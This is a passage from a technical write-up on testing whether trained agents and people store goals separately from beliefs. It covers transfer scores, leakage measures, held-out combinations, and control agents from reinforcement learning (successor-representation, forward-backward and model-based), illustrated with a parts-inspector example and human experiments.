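With the starting numbers (a fault rate of 0.2, a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and costs of 3 and 1), the prior contributes −1.39 and the costs contribute 1.10. An alarm adds 1.39 and silence subtracts 1.39. The table shows how changing one number affects the sum.

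| Setting | Log prior odds | Log likelihood ratio | Log cost ratio | Sum after alarm | Sum after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −1.39 | ±1.39 | 1.10 | 1.10, discard | −1.67, keep |
| Missed fault costs 20 | −1.39 | ±1.39 | 3.00 | 3.00, discard | **0.22, discard** |
| Fault rate is 0.6 | 0.41 | ±1.39 | 1.10 | 2.89, discard | **0.12, discard** |
| Sensor is 55% accurate | −1.39 | ±0.20 | 1.10 | **−0.09, keep** | −0.49, keep |
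| Missed fault costs 9 | −1.39 | ±1.39 | 2.20 | 2.20, discard | −0.58, keep |

Raising the cost of a missed fault to 20, raising the fault rate to 0.6 and cutting the accuracy to 55% each flip one choice. Tripling the cost to 9 flips none, because the sum after silence stays negative until the cost passes 16. At 9, an inspector that ignored the new cost would make the same choices as one that used it perfectly, so a tester could not distinguish them.

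Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, report a milder case of this problem. They trained a small network to combine two noisy signals that were either both weak or both strong. When they tested it on mixtures, with one signal up to five times as strong as the other, it correctly shifted its weight towards the more reliable signal. But they attribute the good generalisation across their tasks partly to the fact that some changes don't require a new response. Strengthening both signals equally, for example, leaves the best weighting unchanged. They also ran reference models that ignored reliability. These fell far short of the optimum, which showed that the tasks as a whole required taking reliability into account. A tester can do the same by scoring a simulated agent that ignores the changed component.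 If that agent does as well as the optimum, the change was too small.

### Measuring how much an agent transfers

Testing whether a single change flips the decision gives only a yes or a no, so it can miss a partial response. Suppose an inspector responds to a change in cost at half the proper strength in log units. When the cost rises from 3 to 20, its log cost ratio rises by 0.95 instead of 1.90. Its sum after silence is then −0.73, so it keeps the part, just as an inspector that ignored the change would. If the tester keeps raising the cost, the half-strength inspector switches at about 85, while the inspector that ignores cost changes never switches.

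Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, designed a score for partial transfer. Participants guessed where a hidden coin had landed, using a cloud of dots as a noisy clue and their experience of where coins usually landed. The score divides the observed change in the weight a person gives to the dots by the change predicted from that person's estimates of the prior and likelihood. A score of 1 means full transfer, and 0 or below means none. The half-strength inspector would score 0.5 if the changes were measured in log units.

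The prediction has to come from the agent's own estimates because an agent may combine its components correctly and still have a wrong value for one of them. Maloney and Zhang call such agents "imperfectly optimal observers". For example, an inspector might believe the fault rate is 0.1 when it is 0.2. At the starting costs it still makes the right choices. At a cost of 20 it wrongly keeps silent parts because its prior is mistaken. Given that prior, it should switch at a cost of 36, and if it does, it has transferred the new cost perfectly.

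The score becomes unreliable when an agent's behaviour hardly depends on one of the components. Some participants in Lin and colleagues' study relied almost entirely on the dots, which made the estimates of their priors very imprecise and produced unrealistic scores. Lin and colleagues excluded outliers and recommend settings that make such extreme weights unlikely.

### Choosing which combinations to hold out

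If the inspector has never encountered a cost of 20, it might fail the test because it can't handle an unfamiliar number. A better design tests a new combination of familiar values. Sato and Kording (2014) did this with people, in an experiment that Kiryakova and colleagues summarise. Participants first did 400 trials with one prior and two levels of sensory noise, then 200 trials with a second prior and only one of the noise levels. Finally, the other noise level returned with the second prior still in place, and the experimenters stopped giving feedback.

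A similar test for the inspector would add a second sensor that is right 95% of the time. The table gives the best choice after silence when the fault rate is 0.2.

| | 80% sensor | 95% sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fault costs 3 | −1.67, keep | −3.23, keep |
| Missed fault costs 20 | 0.22, discard | −1.34, keep (held out) |

An inspector that trains on the other three cells might learn to discard everything whenever a missed fault costs 20, and would then get the held-out cell wrong. But an inspector that learned always to trust the 95% sensor would get it right without weighing the fault rate or the cost. The tester can detect this second shortcut by also raising the fault rate to 0.6. This lifts the sum to 0.46, so the inspector should discard the part even though the better sensor is silent. Held-out combinations should therefore include some where the obvious shortcut gives "keep"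 and the right answer is "discard", and some where the reverse is true.

It also matters whether a new value lies inside or outside the range the agent trained on. Lin and colleagues tested both, and their participants transferred better to a noise level between two familiar ones than to one noisier than both. Similarly, a cost of 20 is an easier test for an inspector trained on costs of 3 and 40 than for one trained on 3 and 9. If the inspector passes after the first training but fails after the second, the likely problem is limited extrapolation rather than a mixing of goals and beliefs.

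### Whether transfer requires probabilities

Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, argue that an agent can pass some Bayesian transfer tests without representing probabilities at all. Their example is Sato and Kording's experiment. Its prior was a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_P^2$, its sensory noise was normal with variance $\sigma_L^2$, and the aim was to minimise the squared error. Given a cue at position $x$, the best guess is the position $z$ that minimises

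$$\frac{(z-x)^2}{\sigma_L^2}+\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{\sigma_P^2}$$

A person could reach the same guess by summing two penalties, one for straying from the cue and one for straying from the usual place. For a new pairing of prior and noise, the person would only need to sum a different pair of penalties.

Lippl and colleagues therefore propose a narrower standard, *probabilistic transfer*, which counts only computations that would be hard to explain without probabilities. One of these is averaging a new reward function over a range of uncertainties. In their suggested experiment, people judge whether an arrow points clockwise or anticlockwise of a striped pattern, and they can opt out for a small guaranteed reward. The experimenter uses their choices to model how uncertain they are about each image. The experimenter then removes the opt-out, makes one answer pay more than the other, and teaches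 this new scheme on only a few kinds of image. Finally, the experimenter brings back the full range of images and tests whether the model from the first task predicts people's choices.

This objection matters less for testing whether components are separate than for testing whether they are probabilities. The person with two penalties still stores them separately and can replace one without changing the other. But that test alone doesn't show that either penalty is a belief. The inspector's cost test is more demanding. An agent that merely added up scores would need the exact number of points each cost is worth against a silent sensor to discard silent parts at a cost of 20 but not at 9.

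Lippl and colleagues similarly point out that a person who drives carefully in the dark might represent how unsure they are, or might just have learned a rule about darkness. A tester can tell these apart by creating the same uncertainty in several ways. For example, the tester could reduce the inspector's sensor to 55% accuracy with dust, then with poor lighting, then with a loose cable. An inspector that represents the sensor's reliability should treat the sensor's alarms the same way each time, provided it knows how each problem affects accuracy.

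### Announcing the change

An agent can't respond to a change it doesn't know about, and the way it finds out determines what a success means.

| Announcement | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The input states that a missed fault now costs 20 | The agent can combine a stated value with what it already holds |
| Cue | A red light, which meant a cost of 20 in training, comes on with a new sensor | The agent can recall a learned value and use it in a new combination |
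| Experience | The agent watches parts from a new supplier and learns which were faulty | The agent can update one component from evidence and then use it |
| Retraining | An engineer adjusts the weights using the new cost, with one sensor only | The new objective carries over to sensors that the retraining left out |

An instruction is the easiest kind of announcement to control, but it gives the agent the new component already separated from the rest, so success doesn't show that the penalties the agent learned in training are stored separately. A cue tests that more directly. Kiryakova and colleagues used one in a game about finding a hidden octopus, where the animal's colour indicated which of two priors applied. Participants adjusted to a new, noisier clue only in the version where the experimenters also told them that the two priors differed in spread. An agent can therefore pass with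 one kind of announcement and fail with another, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the tester used.

When a tester changes an agent's prior through experience, slow learning can look like a lack of separation. Suppose the inspector updates its estimate of the fault rate correctly but treats its old estimate as worth 100 observed parts, 20 of them faulty. If it then watches 100 new parts, 60 of them faulty, its new estimate is 80 out of 200, or 0.4. This is below the 4/7 threshold at which it should start discarding silent parts, so it keeps them and seems to have failed. At a true rate of 0.6, it would have to watch 1,300 parts to reach the threshold. At a rate of 0.8, it would pass the threshold after 163. A tester who uses experience should choose a rate well beyond the threshold and measure what the agent has learned before testing what it does. The experience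 also has to leave out feedback on the agent's own choices, or the agent could learn the new policy directly from that feedback.

If an agent is retrained, its success on the retrained cases is almost no evidence that its objective is separate from its beliefs, because retraining can rewrite a lookup table too. Suppose the engineer retrains the inspector on the 80% sensor with the cost set to 20, and it learns to discard everything. The informative test is then the 95% sensor, which the inspector knows from its original training. With that sensor, it should still keep the parts for which the sensor stays silent.

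Lin and colleagues describe a complementary experiment in which the components change but the best policy stays the same. A learner that stores the components should perform worse for a while after the change, because it has to relearn them, while one that stores only the policy has nothing to relearn and should perform as well as before.

### Measuring leakage

A correct choice after a change doesn't establish that the other components stayed put. *Leakage* is a shift in the measured value of one component caused by an intervention on another. Expressing both in log units makes it a fraction of the intervention. For a change in cost that affects the inspector's belief about a part,

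$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{change in the log odds of a fault}}{\text{change in the log cost ratio}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester raises the penalty for a missed fault from 3 to 20 and asks the inspector, before and after, how likely a part is to be faulty when the alarm sounds. The answer should be 0.5 both times, but it rises to 0.6, which in log odds is a rise from 0 to 0.41. The log of the penalty rose by $\ln(20/3)$, or 1.90, so the leakage is 0.41/1.90, or about 21% of the intervention.

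This inspector passes the choice test. If its belief after silence has risen by the same amount, its sum after silence is 0.63 instead of 0.22, and it correctly discards the part. Testing it across a range of costs would reveal a fault, because with leakage of 21% throughout, it switches at a cost of about 12 instead of 16. But its choices wouldn't show whether it had changed its belief or was overreacting to the cost, since either could produce the same choices.

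The tester can find out which belief has moved by also asking about parts that set off no alarm. If the higher cost raised the inspector's prior, its belief in a fault after silence also rises, from about 0.06 to 0.09. If the higher cost instead made the sensor seem more informative, so that an alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 6 rather than 4 and silence divides them by 6, that belief falls to 0.04. The tester should also check whether changing a belief alters the objective. After raising the fault rate to 0.6, the tester can ask how much the inspector would pay to remove a part that is certainly faulty, and the answer should still be 3.

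These measurements assume that the inspector's reports reflect the beliefs it acts on, but they may not. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines a method meant to elicit a language model's prior through a chain of repeated prompts. In a coin-flipping task, GPT-4o ended up putting nearly all its probability on one extreme value of the coin's bias. The paper attributes this to the repeated prompting, not to a belief about biased coins. Measuring a belief in two ways, such as with a direct question and a bet, gives some protection against this kind of error.

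### Explaining a failed test

Suppose the cost rises to 20 and the inspector still keeps the silent parts. Its objective and beliefs may be entangled, but there are several more ordinary explanations.

The inspector may have missed the announcement. The tester can check this with a question that depends only on the new cost, such as how much the inspector would pay to remove a part that is certainly faulty. If the answer is still 3, the inspector did not take in the new cost, and the test can't show how the inspector would have used it.

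The agent may also lack the skill to do the new task under any conditions. The tester can check this by training a fresh copy with the new combination included from the start. When Kiryakova and colleagues ran this control with people, participants still relied too heavily on the noisy clues. Much of the shortfall in the earlier experiments therefore can't be due to the novelty of the combination. Measuring beliefs separately from choices also helps here. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that a language model might carry out the earlier steps of Bayesian decision-making and still not reach the correct action.

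Unfamiliar input can disrupt an agent regardless of what the input means. A placebo change tests for this. If the tester multiplies both costs by 10, to 30 and 10, the numbers look different but their ratio is still 3, so no choice should change. An inspector that starts discarding silent parts is reacting to the size of the numbers. The tester can also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the parts, and check whether performance drops.

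Entanglement becomes a much better explanation for the inspector's failure if the inspector registers the new cost, can learn the combination when trained on it, and copes with placebo changes. The explanation is stronger still if the same inspector passes when the tester changes the prior or the sensor, because then only its handling of the objective is at fault.

### Controls and statistics

The most important control is to mix familiar combinations in with the new ones. Lin and colleagues stopped showing participants where the coin had landed once the transfer phase began, and that change alone might have affected their behaviour. But participants used the dots the same way as before on familiar combinations, so the missing feedback probably didn't cause the results on new ones.

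Participants may still receive some feedback during the test. In that experiment they continued to see their score when they caught the coin, so the researchers compared the first ten trials on a new combination with the last ten and found no improvement. In a study of timed reaching that Maloney and Zhang describe, Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008) simulated a learner that shifted its timing a little after each penalty or miss. The simulation roughly reproduced people's average timing, but each of its reaches depended on the previous ones, and in 17 of 20 cases its timing was more variable than in training. The human data had neither feature. With an AI agent, the tester can usually prevent learning during the test by freezing the weights and clearing the memory between trials.

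The tester should train several inspectors from different random starting weights and treat each as one observation about the training method, because each may find a different solution. A thousand choices by one inspector show precisely how that inspector behaves, but they are not independent evidence about the method. Lin and colleagues also repeated each of their experiments on a separate group of people, a precaution that is easy to copy with artificial agents.

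Testing for leakage needs particular care because the tester hopes to find none. Maloney and Zhang warn that failing to find a difference between people and an ideal observer may only mean that the experiment was too weak to detect one. The tester should therefore decide in advance how much leakage is small enough to ignore and collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If the limit is 5% of the change from 3 to 20, the inspector's belief after an alarm may move by at most 0.095 in log odds, from 0.5 to about 0.524. If the inspector's reports vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log odds, the tester needs about 77 independent reports before the change and 77 after it to get a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 0.095.

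Those reports should concern parts whose probability of a fault is near 0.5, because small errors near 0 or 1 become large in log odds. If an inspector rounds 0.014 down to 0.01 one day and 0.016 up to 0.02 the next, its belief seems to have shifted by 0.70 in log odds, more than a third of the whole intervention.

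## Control agents whose structure is known

When a trained network fails a transfer test, the network or the test may be at fault. A tester can find out which by first running the test on simple agents built with known structure. An agent that computes its choices from a separate objective and world model should pass, and an agent that stores only the resulting choices should fail. If the agent with stored choices passes, the test has given it a chance to relearn the task. If the agent with separate parts fails, the change made by the test was too small or the agent never registered it.

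Reinforcement learning supplies four useful designs. Each gives every action $a$ in every state $s$ a value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and picks the action with the highest value. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. These agents can see which state they are in, so the tester changes the part of the world model that describes what actions lead to, not the prior or the likelihood.

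### What each agent stores

A *cached-value* agent stores only the values, like the inspector that kept its expected costs and never recalculated them. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and goes on to take action $a'$ in state $s'$, it moves the stored value towards what it has just seen, at a learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$$

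A *successor-representation* agent stores two things. One is the expected discounted number of future visits to each state $s'$, if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows its usual policy $\pi$. The other is a reward weight $w(s')$ for each state. Madarasz (2019), in *Better transfer learning with inferred successor maps*, writes the visits and the resulting values as

$$M^\pi(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{1}(s_{t+k+1}=s')\,\Big|\,s_t=s,a_t=a\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,a,s')\,w(s')$$

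A *model-based planner* stores the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state and the immediate reward $R(s,a)$. It works out the values only when it has to choose:

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

The fourth design comes from *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, which aims to train an agent without rewards so that it can later act well for any reward function, with no further learning or planning. In the *forward-backward* method, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, a task vector $z$ represents the objective. A forward network $F$ summarises where the agent will go, and a backward network $B$ summarises each state as a destination. For a finite set of states, the equations that Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) give in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* become

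$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'),\qquad z=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\,r(s)B(s)\,],\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of state $s'$ in the data. To set a new objective, the tester labels some states with rewards, computes $z$ and leaves both networks alone. The two parts are not fully separate, however, because $F$ takes $z$ as an input: where the agent will go depends on what it is after. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free", since training needs task vectors even though it needs no actual rewards.

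### Swapping the rewards and the corridors

Suppose a robot starts in a hall with two doors. The left door opens onto a corridor to room A, which holds a reward of 10. The right door opens onto a corridor to room B, which holds a reward of 1. Every trip ends in a room, so the discount factor $\gamma$ can be 1. After training, all four agents go left.

For the reward test, the tester carries the robot into each room, where it finds that A now holds 1 and B holds 10. For the transition test, the tester restores the original rewards and crosses the corridors, so that left leads to B and right to A. The tester then puts the robot down in each corridor and lets it walk to the end. In both tests, the robot then returns to the hall and makes one choice, and the right door is the better one.

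The robot must not pass through the hall while it learns about the change, because that would give it feedback on its choice of door. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the same precaution in an experiment with people, who saw the altered sequences only from the second item on.

| Agent | After the reward swap (left, right) | After the corridor swap (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
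| Cached-value | 10, 1: goes left, needs new trips from the hall | 10, 1: goes left, needs new trips from the hall |
| Successor-representation | 1, 10: **switches at once** | 10, 1: goes left, needs new trips from the hall |
| Forward-backward | 1, 10: **switches at once** | 10, 1: goes left, needs retraining on the new layout |
| Model-based planner | 1, 10: **switches at once** | 1, 10: **switches at once** |

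The successor agent's record for the left door contains one visit to A and none to B. When the rewards change, the agent multiplies the same visits by new weights and gets the right answer. When the corridors change, the agent corrects the visits recorded for each corridor, but its record for the hall still has the left door leading to A. The agent can correct the hall record only by making a trip that starts in the hall.

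The forward-backward agent computes the same values from vectors. Suppose half of the labelled examples come from each room, $B$ is (1, 0) for room A and (0, 1) for room B, and $F$ is (2, 0) for the left door and (0, 2) for the right door. The original rewards give $z = (5, 0.5)$, so the left door is worth 10 and the right door 1. Swapping the rewards gives $z = (0.5, 5)$, so the left door is worth 1 and the right door 10. With the original rewards, crossing the corridors changes neither $z$ nor the networks, so the agent keeps going left.

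The cached-value agent may keep choosing the worse door even after more experience. Suppose it has learned from its walks that the left corridor is now worth 1 and the right one 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, repeated trips through the left door lower that door's value from 10 to 5.5, then 3.25, and so on towards 1. The value never falls below 1, which is the right door's outdated value, so the agent switches only if it sometimes tries the right door as an experiment.

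Russek, Momennejad and colleagues ran similar tests in simulated mazes for *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017). Their successor agent immediately took the shortest path to a newly placed reward. When they blocked its usual route, it headed for the barrier instead of taking a detour.

Their successor agent stored visits for states rather than for actions, and compared actions by looking one step ahead. In the hall, such an agent would use its records for the two corridors, which the walks have already corrected, and would pass the transition test. The tester can prevent this by lengthening the corridors and showing the change only at the far end.

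The parts inspector could also be built in the successor style. It would record that 6% of the parts it keeps after silence are faulty, and would store the penalty for missing a fault separately. If that penalty rose from 3 to 20, it would correctly start discarding parts after silence. If the tester instead announced that the fault rate had risen to 60%, the inspector would still use 6% and keep them. It can change its objective immediately but not its beliefs, because it stores the posterior without the prior and likelihood that produced it.

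### When new rewards need a new policy

The successor agent passes the reward swap because the robot has no more decisions to make after choosing a door. Suppose the right corridor also leads to an empty side room C, and the robot has learned to always walk past it to B. The tester puts a reward of 20 in C and shows it to the robot there. The planner then goes right because it can plan to turn into C. The successor agent's record for the right door contains one visit to B and none to C, so it values that door at 1 and goes left.

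When the tester changes only the rewards, the agent fails because its record of visits depends on its old policy. Madarasz points out that the agent tuned that policy to earlier rewards, so the stored visits still implicitly encode them. What looks like a world model therefore contains some of the old objective. A perfectly trained forward-backward agent would pass this test because it learns a different set of visits for each task vector.

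Russek and colleagues also built an agent that stores one-step transitions and recomputes its expected visits before each choice:

$$M^\pi=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $T^\pi$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other under the old policy. This agent handles a blocked path but fails when new rewards require a new policy. An agent can therefore pass the reward and corridor swaps without being a full planner.

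### How a control can mislead

Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that let an agent pass a test its structure should make it fail. But an agent with the right structure can still fail if its parameters are poorly chosen. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compares people with simulated planners and successor agents on the same task, running each agent 1,000 times per condition. Its planner learns rewards at a rate of 0.9 but transitions at a rate of only 0.3.

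In the hall example, one look at each room would change that planner's estimates of the rewards to 1.9 for A and 9.1 for B, so it would switch. One walk down each corridor would leave the left door worth 7.3 and the right door 3.7, so it would still go left. A tester who showed each change only once would therefore mistake this planner for a successor agent. After a second walk down each corridor, the left door would be worth 5.41 and the right door 5.59, so the planner would go right, while the successor agent would keep going left however often it walked the corridors.

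A delay between the change and the test can cause the opposite mistake, because some agents replay stored memories while they wait and use them to update their values. Russek and colleagues' cached-value agent passed none of the three kinds of test without replay but passed all of them with enough replay. A successor agent that replayed 10,000 samples also adapted to rewards that required a new policy. To find out what an agent stores, a tester should therefore test it immediately after the change, before it can replay anything.

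### Limits of zero-shot agents

The forward-backward agent in the hall has perfect networks, but real networks need many observed transitions to learn to predict visits accurately for every policy (*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, 2025). Training on a fixed dataset can also produce errors on actions that the data do not cover (*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed every leftward move from a navigation dataset. After a million learning steps, the standard agent overvalued the missing moves and could not reach either of two targets. A version that suppressed the value of unseen actions reached both. An agent can therefore fail a reward test because of gaps in its data rather than because its objective and world model are entangled.

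Some errors would remain even with complete data. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. Training is also circular, because the policy depends on $F$ and $F$ has to predict where that policy goes. In an environment with only three states, the method had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant should also change the predicted values in a known way, but the method's predictions had a small error.

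Zheng and colleagues remove the circularity by learning visits only for the policy that collected the data. This version converged in the three-state environment and had a higher average score than the original in 8 of 10 benchmark domains, though some of the differences were small. But unlike the original, it depends on an old policy, as the successor agent does. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its choices may be suboptimal when the best policy is more than one step of improvement away from the old one.

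A changed environment causes a different problem. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) shows that a forward-backward agent trained on several environments averages the futures it has seen in them. If the robot trained equally often with straight and crossed corridors, without being told which it was in, each door would lead to A half the time. Both doors would be worth 5.5, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

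Bobrin and colleagues remedy this by adding a second vector $h$, which a separate network infers from a short record of movements without rewards. The forward network then receives both $h$ and $z$. This achieved up to twice the returns of the baselines, including in environments the agent had not trained on. It also lets a tester change $h$ for the world and $z$ for the goal. In a further variant, the training task vectors are drawn from near $h$, which improves performance but means that goals and environments no longer vary independently in training. Tests of that variant should include combinations in which $z$ and $h$ are far apart.

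Jeen and colleagues found a milder effect when they trained agents on simulated bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. The standard forward-backward agent matched a fully informed reference agent in two of three environments at the usual values, but fell short in all three at double those values. The averaging may do less harm here because behaviour between the two trained ones suits a body of medium weight, whereas a compromise between two doors isn't useful.

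Jeen and colleagues also found that, with noisy or missing observations, the standard agent scored less than half as much as the reference agent in five of six cases. Giving the agent a memory of recent observations and actions improved its performance, and brought it close to the reference on one simulated four-legged body. They attribute the failure to two errors: the agent misjudges where it is when $F$ receives poor observations, and misidentifies the task when $B$ does.

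The second cause is leakage from the sensor to the objective. Suppose the robot's camera mistakes each room for the other 20% of the time while the tester is labelling rewards. The original rewards of 10 and 1 then give $z = (4.1, 1.4)$ instead of (5, 0.5), and the agent treats A as worth 8.2 and B as worth 2.8. Repairing the camera afterwards would not correct the objective, because $z$ was computed with the old error rate.

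### Keeping modules separate during learning

An agent can start with separate parts and lose the separation as it learns. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, propose a way to check for this from the learning algorithm alone, before any training. Their modules are the functions that score each action. For these to remain independently modifiable, the feedback signals $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T$ that update them must share no information beyond what is in the record of events $x$ and the current modules $f$:

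$$I(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T\mid x,f)=0$$

The equality holds up to a constant. Nobody can compute this quantity in general, so Chang and colleagues draw the whole learning process as a causal graph and look for hidden variables that feed more than one signal. Their *modularity criterion* gives these results:

- Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, fail because the probabilities must sum to 1 and every update therefore involves all the actions.
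- Methods that learn from several steps of reward at once fail because the same sum of returns enters several updates.
- Single-step methods, such as the cached-value rule above, pass as long as the sequence of decisions contains no cycles.

The modules must also not share weights, which rules out DQN, a widely used method that scores all actions with one network.

Chang and colleagues then trained agents on short tasks and changed one decision in each. A single-step method with separate modules adapted faster than PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, in all nine cases, and up to 13.9 times faster. Giving PPO a separate network for each action helped, but it still adapted more slowly than the modular method. But in a test of whether agents forget an old task while learning another, PPO with separate networks did as well as the modular method, so the modular method's independent feedback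 gave no added benefit there.

An agent can have this kind of modularity without having an objective separate from its beliefs. The cached-value robot can change its value for one door without changing its value for the other, so it meets the criterion, but it fails both swaps because each value combines rewards with transitions. Chang and colleagues also note that the independence holds only within a single update, and that modules come to depend on one another over many updates.

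The successor agent shows how this can happen to an objective and a world model. Russek and colleagues train its reward weights on errors in predicted value, and an outdated record of visits also causes such errors. After the corridor swap, the robot expects 10 from the left door but enters a corridor worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, this error of −9 lowers the weight on room A from 10 to 5.5, although A still holds a reward of 10. If the agent updated each weight only from the reward it found in that room, the mistake about the corridors would not change its objective.

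## How people respond to the same changes

A tester can also compare a trained agent with people, who have already taken most of these tests. People cannot validate a test as a control agent can, because nobody knows in advance how a person stores goals and beliefs. But they show how a capable learner responds when one component changes.

A high score doesn't show whether a person's objective is separate from their beliefs, just as it doesn't for a machine. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* points out that in most experiments, simple methods with no direct access to a prior, a likelihood or a cost function can produce behaviour that is optimal by Bayes' rule.

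### Switching between metamers

Most transfer tests change one component and look for a change in behaviour. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) instead switched people from one pair of prior and cost function to another that called for the same optimal policy, and tested whether the switch affected their behaviour. They wanted to find out whether people make good decisions under uncertainty by building internal models of the prior and the cost function and combining them, or by adjusting their responses through trial and error without needing either model.

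The parts inspector example shows why such a switch can distinguish the accounts. Suppose that, at the same moment, the fault rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the penalty for missing a fault falls from 3 to 1, and the penalty for wasting a sound part rises from 1 to 2. Probability times penalty is 0.6 for faulty parts and 0.8 for sound ones before and after the switch, so the best policy is still to discard after an alarm and keep after silence. But an inspector that stores the fault rate and the penalties separately has to relearn both, and it may learn one sooner than the other. The table gives the sum from the inspection rule at each stage.

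| What the inspector has relearned | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.10, discard | −1.67, keep |
| Only the fault rate | 2.89, discard | **0.12, discard** |
| Only the penalties | **−0.69, keep** | −3.47, keep |
| Both | 1.10, discard | −1.67, keep |

This inspector starts making mistakes that it did not make before the switch, then returns to its old policy. An inspector that learns expected costs by trial and error makes the same choices throughout, as long as it averages over enough parts. After an alarm, its stored cost of keeping a part falls from 1.5 to 0.86, and its stored cost of discarding one falls from 0.5 to 0.29. After silence, the cost of keeping rises from 0.18 to 0.27, and the cost of discarding rises from 0.94 to 1.45. Keeping therefore always has the higher stored cost after an alarm, and discarding always has the higher stored cost after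 silence.

Sohn and Jazayeri ran the test on two tasks that researchers had usually explained in Bayesian terms. One was interval timing. In a common version, people see two flashes and press a key to reproduce the time between them, and their answers lean towards the middle of the range they have experienced. The task suits the method because an experimenter can vary both how often each interval occurs and how errors are scored. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing* (2012), Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar varied the scoring and drew intervals from distributions that ranged from uniform to highly skewed or two-peaked. A metamer could make long intervals more common while penalizing errors on them less.

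The other task was visuomotor rotation, in which people reach for a target while the visual feedback is at an angle to their actual movement, so they have to learn to aim to one side of the target.

The timing results supported the Bayesian account, in which people learn a prior and a cost function, but the rotation results did not. Separate experiments on rotation suggest a possible reason. With practice, people moved from working out a correction to retrieving a stored one, which they could produce even with very little time to prepare. Someone who retrieves a stored correction for each target has no prior or cost function to update.

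However, undisturbed behaviour is weaker evidence than a disturbance. In the inspector's case, the new fault rate adds 1.79 to the sum and the new penalties subtract 1.79, so an inspector that stores the two separately but learns them at the same rate in log units would never make a wrong choice. A disturbance could also have another cause, because people might notice that their results have changed and start experimenting. The direction of the errors helps distinguish these explanations. An inspector that has relearned only the fault rate discards too much, whereas one that is experimenting should sometimes discard too much and sometimes too little.

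### New levels of sensory noise

Kiryakova and colleagues found the clearest failure to transfer in a game where people guessed where an octopus was hiding. In the first experiment, 26 people each made 1,500 guesses. Black and white octopuses hid in different parts of the screen, and one colour's locations were two and a half times as spread out as the other's. A cloud of eight dots gave a noisy clue to each location. For the first 900 trials, the clouds had either a low or a medium spread. The experimenters then added a cloud twice as wide as the medium one.

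How much less should people have trusted the new cloud? If $\sigma_P$ is the spread of the octopuses and $\sigma_L$ the spread of the dots, the best weight on the centre of the cloud is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_L^2/8}$$

The 8 appears because averaging eight dots reduces the noise. For the less spread-out colour, the weight should fall from 0.47 for the medium cloud to 0.18 for the widest, and for the other colour it should fall from 0.85 to 0.58. Participants did not give the widest cloud significantly less weight than the medium one, although they saw the true location after each guess. In the second experiment, where participants were told that the two colours differed in spread, the weight did fall, but both clouds still received far too much. A model in which people weight the dots only by their own internal noise in using them, without balancing the dots against the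 prior, accounted for much of this excess.

Sato and Kording had found transfer in the simpler experiment described earlier, where participants learned one prior at a time. When the noise level returned, those participants immediately gave it a different weight from before. Kiryakova and colleagues' participants might therefore have failed to show transfer because they had to learn two priors at once.

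Lin and colleagues tested that explanation with their coin-catching task. One group of participants learned two priors in separate blocks, and another learned them in mixed trials. Both groups then faced a familiar prior and a familiar noise level in a new combination. On a scale where 1 is full transfer, the average score was 0.59 for the separate-block group and 0.46 for the mixed group. Across both groups, participants scored clearly above 0 and clearly below 1. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the data were about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is only modest evidence that mixing does no harm. But mixing cannot explain the whole shortfall, because people who learned the priors separately still made only about 60% of the change that their own estimates implied.

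In the raw data for new combinations, the weight people gave to the dots varied with the prior but not detectably with the spread of the dots. People differed so much from one another, even during training, that their differences could have hidden a real effect. Transfer became clear only in the transfer score, which accounts for these differences.

The second experiment used entirely new noise levels. Transfer was better inside the familiar range than outside it, but fell short of the ideal in both cases. Both experiments gave similar results with new participants.

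### New priors

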